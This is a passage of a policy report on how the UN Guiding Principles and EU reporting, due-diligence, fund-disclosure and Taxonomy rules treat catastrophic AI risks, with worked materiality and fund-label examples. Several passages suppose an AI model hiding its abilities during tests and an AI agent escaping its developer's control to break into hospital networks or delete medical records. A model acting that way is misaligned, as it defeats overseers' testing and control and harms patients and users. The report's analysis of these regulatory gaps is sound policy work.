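The 2011 Principles seem to have been written without AI disasters in mind, but their text can be read to cover them. A human-rights risk is a potential harm, so it counts before any harm occurs. An engineered epidemic would violate the right to life, and an attack that closed hospitals would violate the right to health as well. Such a disaster would be extreme on all three elements of severity, because it would kill people, affect very large numbers of them and be impossible to remedy. A developer following Principle 24 would then have to address this risk before the leaks, offensive answers and biased results that make up most of the complaints it receives.

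This argument is stronger than the one from the general clause in IFRS S1, because a company cannot dismiss the risk as immaterial to investors and should act on it as well as describe it. It would put catastrophic harm at the second of the four levels of coverage, because a general clause covers it, although that clause gives priority to the worst harms.

How far it works in practice depends on several difficulties, and probability is the hardest of them.

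#### Uncertain probabilities

Nobody reads the Principles as ignoring likelihood, which would require a company that sold spreadsheets to address the most far-fetched disaster before harassment in its own offices. The company has to be able to project how its activity could lead to the harm. This implies some minimum plausibility, but neither the Principles nor the OECD gives a figure.

Once likelihood enters the ranking, it can decide the result. Take a developer with two problems. Its model will almost certainly leak some personal data this year, and there is a small chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. If the developer puts that chance at 1 in 10,000 and simply multiplies, the expected toll is:

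0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

Few people would rank a data leak above that risk. But if the developer puts the annual chance of the disaster at 1 in 100 million, the expected toll falls to 0.1 deaths a year, and the leak may well rank first. Experts' estimates of these risks can easily differ by a factor of 10,000, and the developer makes its own estimate. The OECD expects the company to show that it is monitoring both risks and has processes for responding to whichever it considers more significant at the time. It cites "numerous reports" of people misusing similar AI systems as evidence of likelihood, but no such reports will exist for an unprecedented disaster.

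The interpretive guide's emphasis on severity is therefore the part of the UN framework most useful for addressing catastrophic risk. A developer that followed the guide could not rank the epidemic last simply by assigning it a lower probability. It would have to argue that the risk was implausible, which would be awkward for a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

#### No identifiable victims in advance

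Under the commentary to Principle 18, the purpose of an assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people". A mining company can visit the village below its dam, but the developer of an advanced model cannot meet the victims of an epidemic its model might help cause, because they could be anyone.

The Principles partly allow for cases where a company cannot consult the people at risk, since it may turn to credible independent experts instead. Specialists in biosecurity or AI safety could fill that role, though the commentary mentions human-rights defenders and civil society groups. The phrase "specific people" probably doesn't exclude harm to the public at large, since airlines and drug companies also endanger people they can't name in advance.

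The larger problem is that the usual methods suit harms that people have already felt. Facebook could have learned something useful from interviews, complaints procedures and user feedback, but these methods will not reveal that a model has learned to hide its abilities during tests. People inside the company are more likely to notice that, and the OECD advises companies to have whistleblowing procedures for staff.

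#### Other people's misuse

A developer could say that terrorists caused the harm and that it only supplied a general tool. The OECD's surveillance example suggests that this defence depends on what the developer knew and what precautions it took. If the developer knew from its own tests that the model could help with a weapon, released it without adequate safeguards and sold it to anyone who asked, the harm was foreseeable and the developer probably contributed to it. If it tested thoroughly, blocked dangerous requests and was deceived by a customer with a clean record, its position is closer to the university's.

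The Principles are harder to apply to models that anyone can download. The developer can't close an account or withdraw the model once copies exist, and the OECD acknowledges that licence terms are difficult to enforce on fully downloadable systems. The developer's leverage is therefore almost entirely in the decision to release, which suggests that due diligence should be heaviest at that point. It isn't obvious that an anonymous downloader has a "business relationship" with the developer, but the Principles define the term broadly enough to include any entity directly linked to a company's products. Theft is easier to classify because Principle 13 counts omissions among a company's activities, so a developer that protected its weights poorly could be contributing to any harm the thief does with them.

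If a developer loses control of its own AI system during a test and the system breaks into a hospital's network, the developer has caused the harm, with no customer or criminal to share the blame. Whether it could have foreseen the event would affect how people judged its precautions, but under Principle 22 it should help provide a remedy even for harms it did not foresee. Companies can compensate people for smaller harms, but none could remedy a catastrophe, so protection against one has to come from ranking risks by severity and addressing the worst first.

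#### Voluntary application

The Principles create no new obligations in international law. Companies decide whether to follow them, assess their own conduct, and may withhold information they consider commercially confidential. The OECD's standards are also voluntary, although governments that adhere to them run offices called National Contact Points, where people can complain about a company's conduct. An EU directive makes due diligence binding on some large companies, but in many other places a developer that ignored the Principles would risk little beyond criticism.

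Voluntary standards can still matter in court, since courts may consider what careful companies were doing. According to the commentary to Principle 17, due diligence should help a company answer legal claims but does not automatically absolve it. A developer that had skipped due diligence would have a weaker defense after a disaster.

### How investors use the Principles

Investors usually encounter the Guiding Principles through the rating agencies' screening described in earlier sections. This screening depends on allegations, so it misses most of the potential harms that due diligence is meant to find. Funds that want to assess conduct before an incident can use the Ranking Digital Rights indicators, which compare technology companies' published commitments.

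Investors are businesses themselves, so they have their own responsibility to respect human rights under the Guiding Principles. A shareholder will usually be directly linked to a harm rather than contributing to it, so it should use its leverage over the company. The OECD suggests that investors include harms to people in their portfolio analysis, raise concerns with the company privately, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, if nothing else works, sell.

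Pressure of this kind can produce policies. The OECD cites the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, an investor group that has approached 44 companies since 2022 because they had no public AI principles. In the 2023 round of the benchmark the group uses, 14 more companies had published principles, bringing the total to 47 of 150 (31%). The engagement may not account for all 14, since many companies were writing AI principles in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Publishing principles is also a modest result, because it corresponds only to the policy statement in Principle 16, which precedes due diligence.

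Early investors in private companies may have more influence because they often help shape a young company's plans. They could make an assessment of catastrophic risks a condition of funding. Venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, according to the OECD. Selling shares is a weaker threat in this industry than in most. The OECD notes that only a handful of companies make general-purpose AI or advanced chips, and that customers may be unable to do without them. An index fund has much the same difficulty avoiding these companies.

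### The Taskforce's draft on inequality

A new disclosure framework may turn some of this into standard reporting. The Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures (TISFD) hopes to do for effects on people what similar bodies have done for climate and nature. It published its first draft, Beta Version 0.1, on 26 May 2026 and took comments until 31 July. Morrison (2026), in *TIS(for "Social")FD Releases Draft Disclosure Framework*, explains that companies and financial institutions would report on their "people-related impacts, dependencies, risks, and opportunities". Impacts include harm to people outside the company, while the other three concern the company's own prospects.

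EFRAG, which drafts the EU's reporting standards, compared the draft TISFD framework with those standards in *TISFD Framework Beta v0.1* (2026), a briefing for a July meeting. EFRAG found the overall structure broadly aligned. It counted eleven recommended disclosures in three groups and looked closely at how they deal with companies' actions, remedy and double materiality.

In its case for the framework, the Taskforce warns that AI, along with climate change and the loss of nature, risks "exacerbating inequalities", according to the trade news site ESG Dive. This warning concerns jobs, wages and access to services, and is similar to the effects on workers that the ISSB's staff identified for technology companies. Misuse and loss of control are harder to classify as inequality, although a disaster would usually hurt poor people most. A developer might have to report these risks as impacts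 on people, but only if it recognised them as impacts, and IFRS S1 leaves the same judgement to managers.

The Jamaica Stock Exchange expects the final version of the draft in 2027, after companies have tested it and the Taskforce has held another consultation, so investors who want it to cover AI misuse have at least one more chance to ask.

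## EU reporting and due-diligence rules for companies

The UN Guiding Principles are voluntary for companies, but two EU directives turn parts of them into law. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to publish a sustainability statement in their annual management report. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires a smaller group of very large companies to look for and act on harms to people and the environment. Omnibus I, a package of amendments that entered into force on 18 March 2026, narrowed both directives.

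The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) specify what goes into the statement. Two general standards apply to every company covered by the CSRD. Ten others deal with particular topics, such as climate change, the company's own workforce, and consumers and end-users.

### How a company decides what to report

A company reports on a topic that is material in either sense of double materiality. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general standard as revised in July, tells companies to start with their effects on the world, which it calls impacts. The company examines its activities, its business relationships and the people they affect, lists the actual and potential harms and benefits, and then judges which are material.

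A company judges a harm that has already happened by its severity alone. Severity has the same three elements as in the Guiding Principles (scale, scope and irremediable character), and any one of them can make a harm severe. The company judges a harm that might happen by both severity and likelihood, with severity taking precedence if the harm concerns human rights.

Financial risks have a separate test, which combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its effect on the company's finances.

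When assessing a future harm, companies may count a safeguard only if it is already in place and they can reasonably assume that it works. They may not offset harms against benefits. The standard prescribes no scoring scale, and a company may decide many cases by qualitative reasoning alone.

### A privacy harm and a misuse harm

Suppose a developer of AI models has a turnover of €20 billion. It scores each of the three elements of severity from 1 to 5 and treats an impact as material if its highest score is 4 or more. It also treats an expected yearly loss of €100 million or more as financially material. Another company could choose a different method and different thresholds.

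This year one of its models revealed private details, including medical ones, from the conversations of 50,000 users. The developer scores scale at 3, scope at 3 and irremediable character at 4, since nobody can make the details private again. Severity is therefore 4. The leak has already happened, so its likelihood doesn't matter, and the developer must report it. It also puts the chance of fines and lost business worth €300 million at 50%:

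0.5 × €300 million = €150 million

The leak is therefore material on both tests.

The misuse harm has not happened yet. The developer's security staff believe that criminals could use the model to write software that shuts down a hospital network. Scale is 5 because patients could die, scope is 4 and irremediable character is 5. The staff put the likelihood at 2% a year and the cost to the company at €2 billion:

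0.02 × €2 billion = €40 million

This is below the financial threshold, so an investor relying on financial materiality alone would not learn of it. Its impact materiality depends on how the developer combines severity with likelihood. If the developer multiplied them, the hospital attack would score 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Another leak next year, with a likelihood of 50%, would score 4 × 0.5 = 2, or 20 times as much. The precedence rule should prevent that ranking, since deaths in a hospital are a human-rights harm. The developer would have to treat the attack as material because of its severity, unless it could argue that the attack was too far-fetched to consider.

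However, the developer may never score the attack. Under the revised standard, a company doesn't have to assess every possible impact and should concentrate on areas where material impacts are "deemed likely to arise". It may also dismiss a whole topic after a general review of its business model if the topic is evidently not material. A developer could use these provisions to exclude a rare disaster before considering its severity. This would be difficult to defend if its own security staff had described the attack in writing, because the company must use the reasonable information it can obtain without undue cost or effort.

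### Where AI fits

The standard's list of topics, which companies use as a starting point for their assessment, does not mention AI, but several of the topics can still cover it.

| AI risk | Closest topics in the ESRS | How a company would report it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, bias and content harms | Consumers and end-users: privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination | Under the topic |
| Effects on energy, water and jobs | Climate change (energy); water use; the company's own workers and those in its value chain | Under the topic, though jobs lost elsewhere have no clear place |
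| Misuse | Affected communities: "security-related impacts" | Probably as a matter specific to the company |
| Loss of control | Consumers and end-users: personal safety, if the victims are users | Otherwise as a matter specific to the company |
| Catastrophic harm | None | As a matter specific to the company |

The leak fits S4, the standard on consumers and end-users. According to EFRAG's *ESRS S4* (2026), the developer would describe its policies, how it consults users, how they can complain, its approach to remedy, what it has done about the harm, and any targets. It would also have to explain how it handles conflicts between preventing harm and commercial pressures, for example over data use.

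S4 doesn't cover the hospital attack, because its paragraph 7 excludes "the misuse or unlawful use" of products by consumers and end-users. The exclusion is reasonable for most companies. Otherwise a carmaker, for example, would have to report on drivers who speed. But for an AI developer, it leaves out a large part of what makes the product dangerous. The attack also falls outside S4 because the hospital's patients are not the developer's users.

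Paragraph 7 limits only S4, so it does not seem to exempt a developer from reporting misuse altogether. The general standard covers harms connected with a company through its products and its business relationships, including indirect ones. In one of its examples, a borrower contaminates land and water in breach of environmental standards agreed with its lender, and the harm is still connected with the lender. A developer whose customer uses its AI model to attack a hospital is in much the same position as the lender.

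If the topical standards do not adequately cover a material harm, the company "shall provide entity-specific disclosures", which means it must write its own section. This section should cover governance, strategy, management of the problem, and metrics where they are useful. The duty is firmer than the general clause in IFRS S1 because it applies even where investors would lose nothing. The developer gets little guidance on what to write. The general standard suggests consulting the SASB standards, among others, but the SASB standards have no metric for misuse.

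Loss of control is not misuse, so paragraph 7 does not exclude it. If the developer's AI agent escaped its limits and deleted a user's medical records, the developer could report the incident under S4. If the agent broke into the systems of a company that was never its customer, the developer would again have to write its own section.

### Incidents that an authority has confirmed

S4 also asks companies to disclose human-rights incidents connected with their users, but only those that are substantiated and verified. An incident is substantiated if objective and verifiable information supports it. It is verified only when a court, the OECD or an administrative authority has formally found that it occurred.

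The European Commission added the second condition. EFRAG had proposed to include substantiated incidents that a company identified through its own processes. The final text still mentions such incidents, but it is hard to see how one could qualify before an authority had ruled on it. The Belgian auditors' institute, IBR-IRE, explains in *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS* (2026) that the change is meant to keep complaints and open court cases from counting automatically, since some will prove unfounded.

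This is nearly the opposite of MSCI's approach, which opens a controversy based on public allegations without checking them. A privacy leak would probably reach a data protection authority, whose ruling might come a year or two later. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers might never lead to a formal finding about human rights, so this part of the statement could stay empty. The developer would still have to discuss the break-in elsewhere in the statement if it was a material impact.

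### What the simplification kept and removed

The European Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026. EFRAG's draft cut mandatory datapoints (the separate pieces of information a company reports) by 61%, according to the Commission's explanation in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). Total datapoints fell by more than 70% because the voluntary ones were also removed, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026), a notice from PANA, the Polish audit regulator. EFRAG estimated that companies would save €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031.

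The core of the system remained, including double materiality, the precedence of severity in human-rights cases, and the duty to report company-specific matters. S4 kept its three groups of harms to users, which involve information, personal safety and social inclusion. It also kept the misuse exclusion, which EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025) shows in the 2023 text and two later drafts.

The cuts removed several passages that could have prompted an AI developer to think about more serious harms:

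- an example of online platforms "with potential for online and offline harm"
- an example of the risks to health and safety from developing products too quickly
- a duty to say whether material harms were widespread or systemic, or arose from individual incidents
- a duty to disclose how far cases of disregard for the UN Guiding Principles involving users had been reported among the company's customers and distributors
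- a reference to "low likelihood but high impact events"

The last item concerned companies' dependence on their customers, and its example was a pandemic that changed what people could afford to buy, so it would have been less useful than it sounds. Losing the duty concerning the Guiding Principles matters more for AI, because that duty covered conduct further down the value chain, where misuse happens. Most of the other passages were examples or guidance and did not require companies to mention AI.

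Another change affects risks on the borderline of materiality. EFRAG's draft said that companies were "not required" to disclose immaterial information that the standards prescribe. To keep reports short, the final text says that they "shall not" disclose it, except as clearly labelled supplementary information. A developer that judged a catastrophe immaterial but still wanted to discuss it would have to present that discussion as supplementary.

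Companies also gained wider rights to withhold information, for example to protect trade secrets or when disclosure would seriously damage their commercial position. They must say that they have used the exemption for each datapoint they omit, so investors would at least learn that something was missing. They must also reconsider each omission every year. It is less clear how this would work for a misuse section that a company writes itself, because such a section has no prescribed datapoints.

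### Which companies report, and from when

Neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected to the revised standards before the scrutiny period ended on 4 September 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). The standards appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September and enter into force on 10 November, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026). Companies must use them for financial years from 2027. For 2026, companies that already report may use the revised standards, keep the old ones, or combine the old ones with some of the new relief.

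The CSRD now applies to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and an annual turnover above €450 million, according to INC's *EU* (2026), a notice from a food trade body. The requirement to exceed both thresholds is a poor fit for AI, because a developer can earn a great deal with few staff. A European laboratory with 700 employees and a turnover of €2 billion would not have to report, however capable its models were.

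The laboratory's customers could not easily fill the gap. For example, a large bank that runs its fraud checks on the laboratory's model might want to cover the model's risks in its own statement. The revised standards limit the sustainability information that a reporting company may request from smaller companies in its value chain to what a voluntary standard for small businesses covers. The bank could still ask for more in an ordinary contract negotiation.

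Most of the largest technology companies have their headquarters outside the EU. According to BDO's *30 June 2026 Sustainability Reporting Jurisdictional Update* (2026), they are covered if the group had a turnover above €450 million in the EU in each of the last two years and has an EU subsidiary or branch with a turnover above €200 million. A group with worldwide sales of €40 billion would pass the first test if 1.2% of them (€480 million) were in the EU. A developer that sold access to its models from abroad and kept only a small European office could fail the second test and so fall outside the rules.

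Mondaq's *Omnibus I update* (2026) lists 2028 as the first year these non-EU groups must report on, so their statements should appear in 2029. They will also have lighter standards, which EFRAG published in draft in July 2026 for comment until 31 October. Under the draft, they would report their impacts but not their financial risks, and on every topic except climate they could report only impacts related to the EU. BDO notes that Accountancy Europe, which represents the accountancy profession, has challenged that limit. The limit would matter a great deal for AI because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If a customer in Brazil used the model to shut down a Brazilian hospital, the developer could leave the attack out of its report, even though a customer in Belgium could use the same model for the same kind of attack.

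A European subsidiary that exceeds both thresholds for EU companies would have to report for 2027, a year before its parent, unless an exemption applied. It would report on its own business and value chain. How much it reported about its American parent's model testing would depend on how it treated the parent, which is in effect its supplier.

A company new to reporting may omit the expected financial effects of its risks from its first two sustainability statements, and the corresponding figures from its first four. If its first statement covers 2027, investors may not see those figures until the statement for 2031. Larger companies that already report may omit S4 for years before 2027, so a statement published before 2028 may contain nothing about users.

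### The due-diligence directive

The ESRS "do not mandate behaviour" beyond reporting, so a developer could disclose that its model might cause hospitals to close, accurately describe weak safeguards, and still comply in full. The CSDDD goes further by requiring companies to identify harms, prevent or end them, provide remedy and monitor the results, with fines for those that do not.

Omnibus I sharply cut the scope of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with EU turnover above €1.5 billion, regardless of workforce size. The largest American technology groups meet that threshold, but many specialised AI developers will not. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the changes into national law, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability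 Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026), and the duties start a year later. Omnibus I also dropped a common EU rule on civil liability, so national law decides whether victims can sue.

The directive's duties apply to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". The chain includes suppliers, but on the sales side only partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, so the duties do not generally extend to what customers do with a product. In the OECD's surveillance example, the employer's use of the software to find union organisers would fall outside the developer's chain of activities, although the OECD holds that the developer contributed to the harm.

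One could argue that a developer's own operations include designing and releasing a dangerous model, so the harm begins there. The argument has some force because the directive's annex lists the right to life among the rights it protects. But legislators deliberately limited the directive's coverage of the sales side of the chain, and a court might be reluctant to use "own operations" to restore what they left out.

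The directive works better for harms that a company causes itself. Training a model on private data without a lawful basis is part of the developer's operations, and the annex covers unlawful interference with privacy. If an AI agent escapes during the developer's own tests and disables a hospital's computers, that is also part of the developer's operations, since no customer is involved. The directive doesn't mention such a case, and its requirement to focus on the areas where harm is most likely and most severe might lead a developer to concentrate on its suppliers' factories. Still, such an escape could give a supervisor grounds to ask what precautions the developer had taken.

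### No link to the AI Act's risk assessments

The EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, the same day as the CSDDD. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models against theft. It presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties apply to any provider that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of its turnover, workforce or headquarters. Providers that follow the Code of Practice must always assess the risks of loss of control and several forms of misuse.

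| | CSRD | CSDDD | AI Act, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a company in | Staff and turnover | Staff and turnover | The model's capabilities |
| Misuse by customers | Outside S4, but reportable if material | Generally outside | Assessed under the Code |
| Loss of control | Reportable if material | Arguably covered in the company's own operations | Assessed under the Code |
| Who sees the results | The public | National supervisors, and the public through company reports | Mainly the AI Office |

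Neither sustainability law requires companies to provide the results of the AI Act assessment. The rules on double materiality and S4 do not refer to it. In its explanation of the revised standards, the Commission describes how it aligned them with the CSDDD and checked them against the EU's climate law, but does not mention the AI Act. Greater consistency with other EU legislation was one of the stated aims of the revision, so the Commission could have included a reference to the Act.

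The assessment can still affect the sustainability statement indirectly. A company has to use reasonable information that is available to it without undue cost or effort, and EFRAG lists general risk management among the usual sources. A developer that has spent months assessing whether its model could help with cyberattacks has that information. It would struggle to convince its auditor that misuse was too unlikely to consider while telling the AI Office that the same risk needed strong safeguards. To challenge the company on this, the auditor would have to know about the assessment and ask for it.

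There are good reasons not to publish all of it. A detailed account of how a model can help to build a weapon would help anyone who wanted to build one, and the AI Office can judge such material better than most shareholders can. But a developer could still usefully tell investors whether any of its models falls in the systemic-risk category, when it last assessed them, and whether outsiders took part. The ESRS could cover all this in one datapoint, which would take little extra work for companies that already have the answers.

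## EU rules for investment funds and rating agencies

Investment funds draw on company sustainability statements for the disclosures that EU rules require them to make to their investors. The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has applied since March 2021 and covers asset managers, insurers and pension providers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1288* (2022) contains the detailed requirements and the templates that managers fill in.

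### What a fund discloses

Funds that make stronger sustainability claims must disclose more. Every fund explains how it handles sustainability risks to its returns. An "Article 8" fund, which promotes environmental or social characteristics, also describes those characteristics and how it measures them. An "Article 9" fund has sustainable investment as its objective and, with small exceptions, may hold only sustainable investments. An investment is sustainable if it contributes to an environmental or social objective without significantly harming any other, and the company invested in follows good governance practices.

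The rules describe good governance as sound management structures, employee relations, staff pay and tax compliance. A developer could satisfy all of these without ever testing its models for dangerous abilities.

Article 8 and Article 9 funds must also list their 15 largest investments each year, with the sector and country of each. The list can be shorter if fewer than 15 investments make up half of the fund. For a fund heavily invested in AI, this list may be the most useful part of the report because it names the companies, though readers have to judge the risks themselves.

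### The indicators of harm

The SFDR extends double materiality from companies to fund managers. By 30 June each year, managers with more than 500 employees must publish a statement on the "principal adverse impacts" of their investments, meaning the harm those investments did to people and the environment in the previous calendar year. Smaller managers may instead explain why they don't publish one. The statement covers all the mandatory indicators, at least one environmental and one social indicator from two longer lists, and any others the manager uses.

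Fourteen of the mandatory indicators concern companies. Five are social and nine are environmental, and AI affects the environmental ones mainly through the energy and water that data centres use.

| Social indicator | What the manager reports | Could a company's AI conduct change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of UN and OECD norms | Share of investments in companies involved in breaches of the UN Global Compact or the OECD Guidelines | Yes, if someone judges an AI incident to be a breach |
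| Missing compliance processes | Share in companies with no policy for monitoring compliance with those norms, or no way to handle complaints | Hardly, since a general policy that ignores AI would do |
| Gender pay gap | Average gap | No |
| Women on boards | Average ratio of women to men | No |
| Controversial weapons | Share in companies that make or sell them | Only if the company makes or sells one of four types |

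The UN Global Compact is a set of ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The OECD Guidelines are broader and include consumer protection, so an AI incident could more easily breach them.

The regulation does not say who decides whether a company has breached either set of norms. Many managers buy that judgement from a rating agency, so how the agency classifies a case can determine the figure they report. MSCI, for example, treats a disaster caused by an AI system that escapes its developer's control more severely than one caused by terrorists using the developer's model. A manager relying on MSCI might report a breach only in the first case.

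The manager measures its holdings on at least four dates and reports the average. Suppose that an AI developer makes up 8% of a manager's investments all year, and that an agency fails the developer in May after its AI agent shuts down several hospitals. With measurements at the end of each quarter, the share in breach is:

(0 + 8 + 8 + 8) ÷ 4 = 6%

If the manager sold the shares in August, the figure would be (0 + 8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2%. A holding of the same size in a company caught paying bribes would produce the same numbers, because the indicator records only whether a breach occurred, not how many people it hurt.

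The optional social indicators include incidents of discrimination, severe human-rights incidents, and weak whistleblower protection. Any of these could be relevant to an AI developer, but a manager needs to pick only one optional social indicator and could choose workplace accidents instead.

Managers could also write their own AI indicator, such as the share of their AI investments in developers that publish safety test results. Like the general clause in IFRS S1, this option is weak because a manager that used it would draw attention to a risk that its competitors could leave out.

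Even for energy use, the indicators can make AI companies look better than one might expect. The carbon footprint indicator divides a company's emissions by its enterprise value, which is roughly the market value of its shares plus its debt. Take two invented companies:

- an AI company that emits 10 million tonnes and is worth €2 trillion: 5 tonnes per €1 million invested
- a cement company that emits 5 million tonnes and is worth €10 billion: 500 tonnes per €1 million invested

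If enthusiasm for AI doubled the first company's value, its footprint would fall to 2.5 tonnes without any change in its data centres.

### Controversial weapons

The weapons indicator covers anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. In 2025 the Commission used the same four types to define "prohibited weapons" for the EU's climate benchmarks, indexes designed for low-carbon funds. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2025) links each type to the international treaty that bans it. The Left and the Socialists and Democrats filed two of the three objections to the new definition, and the Parliament rejected both that November, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025).

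The list does not include autonomous weapons. A drone that chose its own targets would count only if it carried one of the four banned types, such as cluster munitions. Tying the list to treaties makes it easy to apply, since managers don't have to decide which weapons are unacceptable. But no treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so governments would probably have to agree to such a ban before autonomous weapons were added.

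Some investors already treat autonomous weapons separately from controversial weapons. A 2025 report by Shareholders for Change lists them as two different concerns about the defence industry, according to a reading list from PRI, the UN-supported investor network.

The indicator would not register misuse of an AI model either. If a terrorist group used a model to develop a biological weapon, the developer would have neither made nor sold the weapon, so its investors would still report zero exposure.

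### The replacement for the current regime

The Commission proposed replacing much of this regime on 20 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0*, the Commission had found that the industry was misusing Articles 8 and 9 as quality labels, that compliance cost too much, and that investors had too little protection. The Council agreed its position in June 2026 and the Parliament endorsed its own on 5 October. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 19 November.

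*SFDR 2.0* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the agreed text had not been released a week after the agreement. Formal adoption was likely by the end of the year, and the new rules would apply two years later, around December 2028.

The agreement creates three voluntary fund categories. A fund in any category must invest at least 70% of its assets according to that category's strategy and may not hold certain companies. The exclusions in the table come from the original proposal, as National Law Review's *SFDR 2.0* (2026) describes it.

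| Category | Intended for | Fossil-fuel exclusions proposed by the Commission | Indicators of harm that William Fry names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG Basics | Funds that consider ESG but don't meet the stricter tests | Companies above a 1% revenue threshold for hard coal and lignite | None, though the fund must disclose its fossil-fuel exposure |
| Transition | Companies on a credible path away from unsustainable activities | Also new coal, oil and gas projects, and some coal power companies | Fossil-fuel exposure; greenhouse gas emissions |
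| Sustainable | Investments that contribute to sustainability goals | Also companies above 10% for oil, 50% for gas or 50% for high-carbon electricity | Greenhouse gas emissions; harm to biodiversity |

The negotiators later softened the Transition exclusions for some fossil-fuel companies that invest enough in cleaner activities. Much of the debate was about fossil fuels, and none of the categories or exclusions mentions AI.

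AI conduct could still matter through the exclusion of companies found to have violated the UN Global Compact or the OECD Guidelines. The EU's rules for Paris-aligned benchmarks, the source of the thresholds in the table, contain this exclusion and two others, for tobacco producers and companies involved in prohibited weapons. The Commission proposed applying all three to every category. A fund that now reports a breach as a percentage would then have to avoid the company.

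Under the current rules, an Article 9 fund must say whether its sustainable investments are aligned with the UN Guiding Principles, which expect a company to look for potential harms before they happen. The proposal drops the "do no significant harm" and good governance tests and relies on exclusions instead. Exclusion is a tougher consequence, but it comes later. A developer that released a dangerous model without any due diligence might be hard to describe as aligned today, but it would probably pass the new exclusion until something went wrong.

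Fund managers also have an incentive to avoid finding violations. If an AI developer were one of a fund's largest holdings, finding it in violation would force the manager to sell the shares and perhaps miss their next rise. The manager may well conclude instead that the evidence is not yet clear enough.

The manager's own yearly statement of harms will also disappear. Both the Council and the Parliament wanted to end it as soon as the new regulation entered into force, according to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0 In Focus* (2026). If the final text does this, many managers may never publish the statement due in June 2027, which would have covered the AI incidents of 2026. Transition and Sustainable funds will still report harms for each product, but ESG Basics funds will not.

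The rules could still cover AI in one place, the detailed list of indicators that the Commission has yet to write, though the indicators William Fry names are all environmental. The Commission planned to consult regulators and the public on such measures during 2027.

### How the Taxonomy treats computing

The EU Taxonomy lists economic activities and the criteria for calling each one environmentally sustainable. An activity must contribute substantially to an environmental objective, do no significant harm to the others, and meet the technical criteria. The company must also meet minimum safeguards. Funds use companies' figures to report how much of their portfolio is aligned with the Taxonomy.

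The climate criteria the Commission adopted in 2021 include two computing activities. One is data processing and hosting, which mostly means data centres. A data centre qualifies if it follows the expected practices in a European code of conduct on energy efficiency, an independent party verifies this, and its cooling systems avoid the most harmful refrigerants. The other is software and data services that help reduce greenhouse gas emissions, for example by balancing an electricity grid. Providers have to show that these lead to substantially lower emissions than the alternatives.

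Neither set of criteria covers what else the computing is used for. Two equally efficient data centres would qualify equally, even if one ran weather forecasts and the other trained a model that could write malware. The model itself would rarely qualify, since reducing emissions isn't its main purpose.

The minimum safeguards are more promising for AI. They require a company to have procedures that align it with the OECD Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles, including the International Bill of Human Rights. This includes the full process of human-rights due diligence, which prioritises the most severe harms. The safeguards apply to the company that carries out the activity, so in principle a cloud company could lose the green status of its data centres if it ignored the risk of its AI models helping with a biological attack.

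In practice, the company assesses its own procedures, and the safeguards contain no instruction to consider AI. A company that checks its suppliers' factories thoroughly could easily regard that as enough. It would also risk little by leaving AI out, as the following example shows.

### A fund full of AI companies

Suppose that a €1 billion fund wants the new Sustainable label. It invests €750 million in AI and cloud companies, and €250 million in wind and solar companies. The AI and cloud companies earn 4% of their turnover from data centres that meet the Taxonomy criteria, and the energy companies earn 72% from aligned activities. The aligned share of the fund is:

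- AI and cloud: €750 million × 0.04 = €30 million
- wind and solar: €250 million × 0.72 = €180 million
- total: €210 million, or 21% of the fund

William Fry reports that a Sustainable fund with at least 20% in Taxonomy-aligned activities counts as meeting the 70% threshold. Such a fund would qualify with three quarters of its money in AI if it held no excluded companies and the final text added no further conditions.

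Suppose criminals use one developer's model to attack hospitals, and that developer makes up 10% of the fund. If the manager decided that the developer had failed the minimum safeguards, the fund's aligned investments would fall by only the aligned part of that holding, €100 million × 0.04 = €4 million. Its aligned share would fall to 20.6%, and it would keep the label. The fund would have to sell the holding only if the manager also found that the developer had violated the UN or OECD norms.

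The label tells investors that a fund contributes to environmental or social goals and avoids a short list of harmful businesses. It was arguably never meant to certify that AI models are safe. The rules do not require anyone to check a fund's biggest holdings for the risk of a catastrophe, though an investor who bought this fund because it was called "sustainable" might reasonably assume that someone had.

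Until the new regime applies, the manager could sell the same portfolio as an Article 8 fund by promoting, for example, low emissions per euro invested. The high market value of AI companies would make low emissions per euro easier to achieve. The SFDR does not require a minimum share of the portfolio to meet the promise.

### The regulation of rating agencies

Funds rely heavily on ESG ratings, and the EU has begun to regulate the agencies that sell them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the agencies directly, with support from national regulators.

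An ESG rating agency needs ESMA's authorisation to operate in the EU, though small agencies can register under a lighter regime and agencies based outside the EU have other routes, such as recognition. According to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* (2026), agencies already active on 2 January 2025 had to notify ESMA that they wished to continue, and had to apply by 2 November 2026.

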